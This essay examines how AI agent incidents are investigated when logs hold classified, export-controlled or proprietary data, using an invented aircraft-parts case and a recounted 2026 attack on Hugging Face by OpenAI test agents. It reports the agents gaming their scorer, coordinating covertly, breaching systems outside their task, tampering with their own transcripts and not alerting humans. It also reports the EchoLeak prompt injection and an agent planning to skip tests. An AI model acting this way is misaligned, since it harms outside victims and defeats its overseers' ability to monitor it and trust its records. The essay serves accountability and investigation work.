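# Investigating AI failures when the logs are secret

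## What records does it take to reconstruct an AI failure?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what it was meant or allowed to do. Investigators try to work out why it happened so that someone can fix the fault before it causes another incident. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have long had formal systems for this. The records an AI system leaves are the text that went into a model, the text that came out, and the actions that followed. Without them, an investigator sees little more than the outcome, and the same outcome can have several possible causes that need different fixes.

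The records of an AI system used in a ministry, a hospital or an arms factory often contain secrets, because they copy the information the system handles. Some of it may be classified, meaning that a government has formally marked it as damaging to national security if disclosed and lets only approved people see it. Some may be technical data, the information needed to design, make, repair or use controlled goods such as military aircraft, which export law restricts even when no goods are shipped. Privacy law protects people's names and personal details. The company that built the model may regard other parts of the record as trade secrets. How much these restrictions hinder an investigation depends on which records it needs.

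### What one step of an activity log holds

Records matter most when the AI system is an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines an agent as a system that acts directly in the world to achieve long-horizon goals, with little human intervention. An image classifier hardly qualifies, since it only produces an output for someone else to use. Most current agents consist of a language model and ordinary software around it, called scaffolding. The scaffolding assembles the model's input, reads its output and carries out the actions the output calls for, such as searching a database or sending an email. It then adds the result to the input and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the task ends.

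Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* how agents change the investigator's job. An incident with a conventional AI system may come down to one input and one output, but an incident with an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads, and the mistake may occur many steps before the harm.

The activity log is the stored record of that sequence. Each step begins when the scaffolding assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the system prompt, the user's request, earlier messages, and any documents the agent has retrieved. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or from the operator (the organization that runs the agent). The model then writes its chain of thought, which is its reasoning before it answers or acts. It may also write a tool call, which is an instruction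 to another program, and that program returns a result. A full log contains all of these items, along with the time and the model version.

Some research tools already record this much detail. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes one, TRACE, which saves the complete context before each model call, the request as sent to the model's provider, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory and files. A researcher can then read what was in the agent's context at each step instead of guessing from the final output. TRACE also saves both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because the model behind a name can change.

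Coarser logs are easier to keep but much less useful. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, does not count a method as recording individual calls if it captures only run-level events or only messages between agents. It also matters whether the software writes a record before or after the action. *L3M* (2026) presents agent software that gives each record a number and a millisecond timestamp, and stores the command for an action before the action starts. Even so, if a crash comes after an action but before its result is recorded, the log shows that the agent issued the command but not whether the action happened.

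### The maintenance case

In an invented example, the maintenance case, a defence contractor uses an AI agent to decide whether used engine parts may go back into an aircraft. The agent passes a part with 350 hours of use. The current limit for that part is 400 hours for flight profile A and 320 hours for profile B. This aircraft flew profile B, so the part was 30 hours over its limit.

The agent may have retrieved an old table, which gave 400 hours for profile B, and applied it correctly. Or it may have had the current table and mistaken profile B for profile A. Either way it compares 350 with 400 and passes the part, so investigators can't tell from the decision alone which error occurred. If the table was old, the document store needs fixing, and every other part the agent judged by that table needs rechecking. Fixing the document store wouldn't help if the agent mistook the profile, which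 suggests a fault in the model or its instructions.

The log entry for the decision holds the following:

| Part of the entry | Content in the maintenance case | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Check the part's hours against the current limit, then release or reject it | None assumed |
| Work order | 350 hours of use, with the name of the mechanic who removed the part | Personal data |
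| Retrieved table | Hour limits for each flight profile | Technical data |
| Retrieved flight record | The aircraft flew profile B | Classified information |
| Chain of thought | The working that led to the decision | Company secret |
| Tool call and result | An order to release the part, and the stock system's confirmation | None assumed |
| Time and model version | When the agent decided, and which model it ran on | None assumed |

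Almost everything that could settle the matter is restricted. The unrestricted rows show what the agent had to do, that it released the part, when, and on which model. To get further, an investigator has to see the table and the flight record. If the entry contains the old table, that alone explains the decision. If it contains the current table and a flight record that shows profile B, the agent mishandled them. The chain of thought may then show where the error occurred, depending on its wording. The words "profile A, so the limit is 400" would point to a mistaken profile, but "limit 400, part at 350, pass" would fit both explanations. The mechanic's name is the only restricted item that is easy to do without, unless someone needs to ask the mechanic about the hours on the work order.

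### Which record tests which cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out a general framework for working out what caused an AI agent's failure. The framework draws on the study of human error, in which accident investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to the last person's slip. For AI agents, the chain has three kinds of cause.

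System factors belong to the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Even with full access, it can be hard to identify which of them caused a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. The company's best explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

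Contextual factors are conditions particular to the occasion, such as a vague request, a tool that fails, or a web page with false or malicious text. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent responds to those conditions. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a poor course of action, or carry out a sound choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for visible faults in output and behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind behind them.

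One incident can have causes of all three kinds, because the system and the context create the conditions in which a cognitive error arises. In the maintenance case, an old table is a contextual factor, but it may have been present because of a system factor, such as scaffolding that doesn't filter out superseded documents. A mistaken profile is a cognitive error, and a system prompt with no instruction to confirm the profile could have made that error more likely.

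Ezell and colleagues call for three kinds of information to test such suspicions: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The table below summarizes how they match records to causes and adds what each record would settle in the maintenance case.

| Record | Causes it helps to test | Use in the maintenance case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log: system prompt, scaffolding logs | System | Did the instructions require a check of the table's date? Did the search software filter out old tables? |
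| Activity log: user's request, retrieved material | Contextual | Which table and which flight record did the agent receive? |
| Activity log: chain of thought, outputs and actions, times and identifiers | All three | At which point did the figure of 400 enter? |
| System documentation, change logs, scaffolding code | System | Had the contractor or the developer changed anything shortly before? |
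| Access to the model, with its version and settings | All three, mainly through reconstruction | Does the model make the same mistake again on the same input? |
| Tool information: version, state, errors | Contextual | Did the document store hold the current table that day, and did the search work? |

The matching is too narrow because it treats prompts and retrieved material as evidence of contextual causes but not of cognitive errors. To establish that the agent mistook B for A, an investigator must first show that it received B. A chain of thought that reads "profile A" would look the same if the flight record itself had contained the wrong letter. Investigators therefore need both the agent's inputs and a record of how it interpreted them to establish a cognitive error.

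The chain of thought can be very revealing, but it also needs caution. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent planned, in its chain of thought, to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. They also cite research showing that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and that penalising such plans during training can lead a model to hide the behaviour. An investigator should therefore treat the chain of thought as a lead and check it against the inputs and actions.

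The EchoLeak case shows how much investigators can learn without these records. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had let the malicious text in and the confidential data out. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a genuine request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults need different fixes, and to find out which occurred and whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning, the outputs and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

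### Context and memory that vanish after a run

Much of this evidence is short-lived. Unless something copies the model's context during the run, it may be gone when the run ends. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that text planted by an attacker may be present only before or during execution, and they recommend storing the full context in a tamper-proof form. They ask for a version number for each outside document, or the whole text if it has none. They also want a full record of any memory the agent can write to.

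Suppose the log in the maintenance case gives only the name of the file that the agent opened, and the contractor replaces the table whenever the limits change. An investigator who opens the file a month later will find the current table, which lists 320 hours for profile B. The investigator may then wrongly conclude that the agent misread the table, and the log would contain nothing to correct the mistake.

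*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes something close to this in the traces that an agent named OpenClaw leaves on a computer. OpenClaw keeps its memory mainly in plain text files, and its instructions tell it to read the two most recent daily files when a session starts. The traces can include a list of the files that the software inserted into the model's context, with each file's name, location and character count. An investigator can use this list and other traces to build an approximate timeline of what the model had in its context. The character count would not show which edition of the engine table the model had if the two editions differ only in that one figure, because 400 and 320 are the same length. The traces also mark where the software replaced a long context with a summary, so an investigator can at least see where details may have been lost.

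Even a complete record of what the agent retrieved can mislead, because the agent may not have used all of it. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) proposes a recording method that distinguishes retrieval from use. The method records where each piece of remembered text was placed, such as in a prompt or a tool result, and links that delivery to a recorded model call that completed a step. In the maintenance case, the search might have returned the current table, but the scaffolding might have left it out of the model call that produced the decision, for lack of space. The search log would still show the current table, so investigators would need a log of the model's inputs to see that it was left out.

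Running the agent again does not reliably fill such gaps. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, calls a second run "a new experiment" because model weights and routing can change without notice. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for the same model version and runtime environment when an investigation needs to reconstruct an incident. Repeated runs can still help test an explanation. If the agent confuses the two profiles in a fifth of new runs on identical inputs, the mistaken-profile explanation becomes more plausible, but this test requires a complete record of the original inputs.

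The record must also be trustworthy. *NovaFabric* states, "A log anyone can edit is not evidence." Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent could itself alter logs to hide malicious activity if someone had programmed or compromised it to do so.

Some of the necessary records come from the organisation and never pass through the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among these changes to the design after deployment, documented safeguards, and the routes by which staff approve or escalate decisions. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly distinguish the autonomy a design allows from the autonomy the agent exercised during the incident. If the contractor's rules required an engineer to countersign each release, the investigator needs to know whether one did, and whether the engineer saw the table or only the agent's verdict.

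### What US agencies ask operators to do

In October 2026 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued joint guidance on such events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* lists ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The fifth practice, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", belongs to the response stage, alongside stopping the unwanted activity, and comes before the practices on resuming work and notifying the government. An operator following this guidance gathers evidence during the incident, when the context and the temporary files may still exist.

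Several of the preparatory steps would also produce evidence or help investigators interpret it. The agencies advise operators to give agents instructions with a clear task scope, which gives investigators a standard for judging later conduct, and to send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. But the agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, to help prevent unauthorised coordination between agents. Discarding a machine after a run destroys any log stored only on that machine, so the operator has to copy logs elsewhere while the agent is still working.

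The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies add that it may suit those who deploy them. It centres on control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action that an attacker prompted through planted text counts as instructed, so it is not a control incident. Somebody therefore has to read the agent's inputs to classify an event, because they need to know whether anyone told the agent to act as it did. The maintenance case would probably not count as a control incident, because the contractor asked the agent to judge the part and the agent judged it wrongly.

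Nor do the agencies regard the subject as finished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026 and names monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's official name for all AI.)

### Existence, access and publication

Secrecy can obstruct an investigation at three points. The record may not exist, the investigator may not be allowed to read it, or they may read it but be unable to publish what it shows. Solving one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

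Whether a record exists depends on what the operator, the developer and the tool suppliers chose to store, and for how long. A provider that deletes prompts on a schedule, or never keeps them under a zero data retention arrangement, may have nothing to hand over. The retention period matters because people often notice an incident before any monitor does. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. If an inspector finds the engine part six weeks after its release, the log must have been kept for those six weeks, even though nobody knew it was important. The record may also be split between companies. Chan and colleagues observe that the operator's logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's logs are better for understanding the effects of the tool itself.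 In the maintenance case, the contractor might hold the agent's log while another company holds the history of the document store.

Access concerns who may read a record that exists. Chan and colleagues distinguish two scales of access, granularity and quantity. Granularity ranges from summary statistics, through individual records without identities, to records that identify people. Quantity ranges from every record, through the results of approved searches, to particular records for which the reader must give a compelling reason. They would grant the least access that serves a legitimate purpose. In the maintenance case, the contractor can easily remove the mechanic's name. Summary statistics could show how many parts the agent had passed using old tables, but not why it passed this one. To find that out, somebody has to read the table and the flight profile, and the law may allow different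 people to see each.

Deciding what to publish is separate from deciding what to record or show investigators, because it concerns people who will never see the log. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators keep complete inputs and outputs for every component, include only redacted or non-sensitive portions in an incident report, and give investigators fuller logs on request. Pustozerova and colleagues also separate the evidence needed to reconstruct an incident from the information that a report discloses. They warn that where reporting is mandatory, an attacker could provoke an incident to make the victim disclose its secrets.

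Restricted publication also has drawbacks. Ezell and colleagues note that confidential investigations are likely to stay with a few parties, such as regulators, who may lack the technical expertise to analyse an AI incident in depth, and that outsiders then have little means of checking the result. An investigator in the maintenance case might read the whole entry, establish that the agent used a superseded table, and publish only that finding, without disclosing any limits or flight profiles. The contractor would know what to repair, but everyone else would have to trust the finding without seeing the evidence.

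## What could outside investigators see in the OpenAI and Hugging Face case?

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigated a cyberattack by AI agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had been testing. OpenAI let them read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts on its premises, then decided which non-public details they could publish. It cited intellectual property for most of what it removed. The case shows that company secrets can limit an investigation even when nobody needs a security clearance to read the logs.

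### The attack and its motive

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code, the flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It started on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

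In the first public accounts, the motive was theft. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), published the day after OpenAI acknowledged its role, described a plot to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A victim's records mainly show what the intruders did, whereas the investigators could also read the agents' chains of thought.

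They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Better protection for the answers would therefore have done little to stop the agents, which already had the answers and wanted to get them past the scorer.

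### What METR asked for and the terms it accepted

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another research organisation, and joined the inquiry under contract to METR. On 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for such investigations. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. Investigators would work out what the agents did and how they reasoned, trace the behaviour to its origin in training, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

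The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder describes it, with what the investigators got.

| METR's request in July | Access in the August inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5 per cent of the agents, but not of the unreleased research model behind nearly all the others |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of which arrived on the third visit |
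| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the agreed questions did not cover training |
| Ideally, ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes | None, for the same reason |

METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to a narrow investigation and first offered two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It later invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August and for 15 and 16 August, making six days in all.

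OpenAI also set the period the inquiry covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. This period left out the earlier activity that led up to the breach, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates to May. It also left out agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

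Within that period, the investigators could examine which models took part, what instructions those models had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the question of whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. In the framework of Ezell and colleagues, the inquiry could examine contextual factors and the agents' visible errors, but few of the system factors that contributed to those errors.

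METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

### Records that the investigators lacked

The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that they recovered from the message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, meaning the text exactly as the model wrote it.

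The outside investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could no longer use it either. So the investigators couldn't put the model in a similar situation to see whether it attacked again, or change one condition, such as the impossible task, to see whether it behaved better. The equivalent in the maintenance case would be if the contractor withdrew the agent the day after the faulty release and let nobody test how often it confuses two flight profiles.

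Nor did they have direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They had to ask for each dataset and rely on OpenAI's staff to extract it.

Some records were missing for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these within its limits on time and computing power. The investigators estimated them by finding moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and spacing the actions between those moments evenly. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so the investigators could check their estimates, which were quite accurate in most cases. But when two agents made similar discoveries close together, the investigators could not always tell which came first.

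Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and for some time nobody noticed. Others tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them in its analysis.

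### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

Investigators who get their records from the organisation they are investigating need to know what they haven't received. In this case, they could use the message board to check. An agent must have written each message on it, so a complete set of transcripts would show which agent wrote each one and the action that posted it.

On the second visit the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and used an analysis agent to trace who wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the author of only three. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts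 held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, so the investigators had lacked most of it on their first two visits.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the message board and came from the main days of the incident. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They could link six others to a particular agent but not to an action, and they could not trace the remaining one.

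From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95 per cent of the messages. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, because if the true share had been only 95 per cent, a random sample of 100 would have produced 99 or more matches about 4 per cent of the time. The transcripts recorded a smaller share of the activity, a little over 90 per cent, because some broke off early and others lost short stretches when an agent's working environment was reset.

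With a sample of 100, the test would probably not reveal that one transcript was missing, even the most important one. It also didn't cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, although the investigators' other searches suggested that these were a small minority. And it relied on OpenAI for both the board and the transcripts.

Even so, other investigators could borrow the method, because it compares two records and needs very little of their content. In the maintenance case, an investigator could draw 100 part releases at random from the stock system and check whether the agent's log has an entry for each, using only the part numbers and times. Someone without a clearance might be able to do this, because it would not require opening any flight records.

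The investigators could conclude more as they received more transcripts. After the first visit, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. After the second, they had sorted the messages into basic categories but were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. The third dataset let them see which agents had written and read a given message, and so piece together how several large projects to fool the scorer had led to the attack. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in a project, but now found that it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. They did not learn until this visit that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, which is why investigators need tamper-evident records as well as complete ones.

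OpenAI did not have to provide the larger dataset. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose the second option. It invited them back on 12 August, after they submitted a revised report warning that most of the relevant activity was probably missing. Their only leverage may have been the prospect of publishing that warning.

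### Thirty excerpts in the agents' own words

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it kept the right to remove any other non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version for OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty for intellectual property reasons, and the investigators paraphrased others.

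The investigators put paraphrases in curly brackets and, within them, used angle brackets for any part whose original meaning they were unsure of. Readers can therefore tell which words an agent wrote and which are an interpretation, but they cannot check the interpretation.

One of the seven questions was whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions, and the investigators wanted to know whether any agent had tried to deceive people as well as automatic filters. The answer sometimes depends on a single word. In one paraphrased passage, an agent considers a method because it would look "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued from the context that this meant less suspicious to a filter, not to a person. Readers would need the original passage to judge that for themselves, but the public has only the paraphrase and the interpretation of a model whose assessments sometimes included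 excuses for the agents.

The same thing could happen in the maintenance case. A contractor that wants to protect its model might allow only a paraphrase of "profile A, so the limit is 400", such as "the agent found the part to be within its limit". That would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had used an old table or the wrong profile. To be useful, the paraphrase would have to keep the agent's reference to profile A.

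OpenAI also removed parts of the investigators' methods, including how they had allowed for resets when estimating times. By one calculation, resets had erased 7.5 per cent of the agents' running time after they found the message board. The investigators thought this too high and put the loss of activity at 3 to 4 per cent, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't follow the adjustment. The lower figure is probably about right, because it agrees with the message-tracing test. Other redactions covered how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, and how large the agents' budgets were.

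The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction where it occurred. To deal with cuts that readers can't see, the investigators also put a redaction summary statement on the first page, where they state that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful because people who saw the full text can vouch for the shortened one without revealing what was removed. But the statement covers only information important to the investigators' conclusions, and they could reach conclusions only on the seven agreed questions.

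Despite these restrictions, the public learned more about the agents' reasoning from the outsiders than from the company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out the same day, 26 August. The blogger Zvi (2026) observed in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning.

### The dispute over independence

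Several critics argued that an inquiry on these terms could not be truly independent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made this argument in the Guardian. As far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They said no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it, and called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. They would still let the law protect certain confidential information. They object more to a company's power to refuse or limit an investigation than to METR's work.

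Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. On 30 September, METR's president testified about the incident to the subcommittee that Hawley chairs (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

*METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) is harsher and criticizes the evidence itself. It objects that OpenAI picked the transcripts for the first two visits, that the analysis relied on a model involved in the incident, and that policymakers received "a claim and no artifact to replay". The first objection is much weaker now that the third dataset has passed the tracing test. The last is harder to answer, because another team can't repeat the analysis without the transcripts. A second reading would be worth having, given how often the analysis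 agents made mistakes.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. In the institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she points out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. Her comparison is strongest as a criticism of OpenAI's decision to withhold the model and infrastructure. OpenAI gave the investigators fairly generous access to the transcripts, and it restricted what they could publish much more than what they could read.

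Before these critics wrote, METR had addressed its independence in a footnote to the report. Wijk and colleagues explain there that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and does not want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about incidents. They knew their conduct might lead developers to keep outsiders away next time, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their judgments during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

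Readers can't tell which passages those judgments affected. But the investigators reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack, that many had recognised it as outside their task, and that none had tried to alert a human. The inclusion of such damaging findings suggests that OpenAI's influence didn't soften the report a great deal. Its control over the questions mattered more. Why the safeguards failed and whether the planned fixes will work are questions about the company's own conduct, and the public has to rely on OpenAI's report and on advisers that OpenAI engaged, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to answer them.

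METR's defence also depends on access being voluntary. An organisation that needs an invitation to the next investigation has good reason to accept narrow terms and to be careful with the company that invites it, and a limited inquiry told the public much more than it would have learned without one. But this doesn't justify keeping access voluntary, and a federal investigator of the kind Arnold and Llerena propose would not need to be invited back.

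## What does classification do to an AI system's logs?

OpenAI chose what to remove from the Hugging Face report and could have published more. But an operator whose log contains classified information may show the log only to people the government has approved, even if it wants outsiders to find the fault. Staff who show the log to anyone else face penalties that include losing their own access.

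### How information becomes classified

The US classification rules come mainly from *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which is still in force. It sets three levels based on the harm that disclosure could be expected to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

Original classification is the first decision to protect a piece of information. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can make it. The information must belong to the government or be under its control, and it must fall into one of eight categories, such as military operations or weapons systems. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. In the maintenance case, an official might have decided that the flight profiles of this type of aircraft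 are Secret because they reveal its missions.

The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. An agency therefore can't lawfully classify a log to hide an AI tool's mistake. But it can still classify the flight data in the log, and the mistake may be impossible to explain without that data.

Derivative classification happens whenever someone copies, extracts or summarises classified information. The person needs no special authority but must carry the original marking over to the new document. It is much more common than original classification. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper reports about 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones in 2017. The government has published no totals since,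 because the agencies' data were so poor.

AI agents copy, extract and summarise constantly, so nearly everything they write from classified sources needs a derivative marking. The order assigns this marking to trained people, and each document must identify the person who marked it. An agent can write summaries much faster than employees can check them. Harper wants agencies to count the derivative decisions that new technologies generate on classified networks.

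To read classified information, a person needs an official finding of eligibility (usually called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. An investigator with a Top Secret clearance has no right to open the Secret flight record unless the work requires it. An agency can also require other agencies to get its consent before passing on its information, so sharing a log that draws on several agencies' documents may take several permissions.

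The order has an emergency exception that lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for access when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. If other aircraft were still flying with worn parts, an agency might use the exception to show the flight records to an uncleared engine specialist. The agency would find it hard to use the exception for a study of the cause once the aircraft were on the ground.

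### How one flight record makes a log Secret

Under the federal marking rules in the eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, the author of a document marks each portion, usually a paragraph, with its classification level, then marks the whole document at the highest level of any portion. The table applies this rule to the maintenance case, assuming that only the flight profile is classified.

| Part of the log entry | Level on its own | Reason |
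|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool call | Unclassified | They do not mention the profile |
| Work order showing 350 hours | Unclassified | Privacy law still protects the mechanic's name |
| Table of hour limits | Unclassified | Export law still restricts it |
| Flight record showing profile B | Secret | An official classified the profile |
| Chain of thought: "profile B, so the limit is 400" | Secret | It repeats the flight record |
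| Chain of thought: "limit 400, part at 350, pass" | Probably unclassified | It repeats only the table and the work order |
| The whole entry | Secret | It contains a Secret portion |

The more informative chain of thought is also more restricted. A log that included it would show that the agent had read the profile correctly and applied an out-of-date limit, but it would have to state the profile to do so. A summary for a manager that mentioned profile B would need the same marking, even if the model wrote it in new words.

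A classification marking spreads further in an agent's logs than in ordinary documents. Someone who replies to a classified email must mark the reply for the whole string of messages beneath it. An agent's context resembles such a string, because the scaffolding sends earlier material back to the model at every step. Suppose the agent checks 100 parts in one session and opens the Secret flight record while checking the seventh. If the record stays in the context and the log saves the full context each time, at least 94 saved contexts will contain it, most of them for parts that have nothing to do with that flight.

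Poor marking makes the problem worse. When software draws an answer from a database and cannot determine the correct marking, the rules default to the highest level of anything in the database. This rule would plausibly cover an agent's answer from a document store. If the store held one Top Secret file, an answer about an ordinary bolt could be marked Top Secret, and an investigator cleared only to Secret could not read it. The rules also forbid using such an answer as the basis for marking another document. Somebody would have to check the sources or the official classification guides to find out which parts of the log are really secret.

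Operators can avoid some of this when they design the log. Under the Obama order, if classified material makes up only a small part of a document, authors must put it in a separate addendum where practicable. The marking rules classify a link by its own text, not by the document it leads to. The contractor could therefore log a neutral reference to the exact version of the flight record and keep the record itself in a Secret store. An uncleared investigator could then see that the agent had opened the record, and a cleared one could read it. But this works only if the software also separates any chain of thought that repeats the profile and nobody replaces the stored version.

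Information from allies can follow different access rules. NATO has a fourth level, NATO Restricted, which sits below NATO Confidential and has no US equivalent. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage, and agencies must protect it at least as well as the government or organisation that supplied it. If the supplier's standards allow, an agency may show it to people who need to know but have neither a clearance nor a nondisclosure agreement. An uncleared investigator might therefore be able to read the flight record if it came from an allied exercise and was marked NATO Restricted, whereas a US record marked Confidential, the lowest American level, would normally require a clearance.

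### Harmless entries that are secret together

Removing every mention of the profile might not make the entry unclassified. Suppose an investigator has only the work order, the current table and the finding that the release broke the limit. None of these mentions which profile the aircraft flew, but the part's hours were within the limit for profile A, so the investigator can infer that the aircraft flew profile B.

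The order covers this situation through classification by compilation, which lets an agency classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items do not, and that connection meets the normal standard for classification. In the maintenance case, this could extend to the investigator's conclusion. "The agent wrongly took the profile to be A" reveals the actual profile when there are only two. "The agent used a superseded table" is safer, but if the report also said that the release was wrong, a reader who had the current table and the part's hours could still work out the profile.

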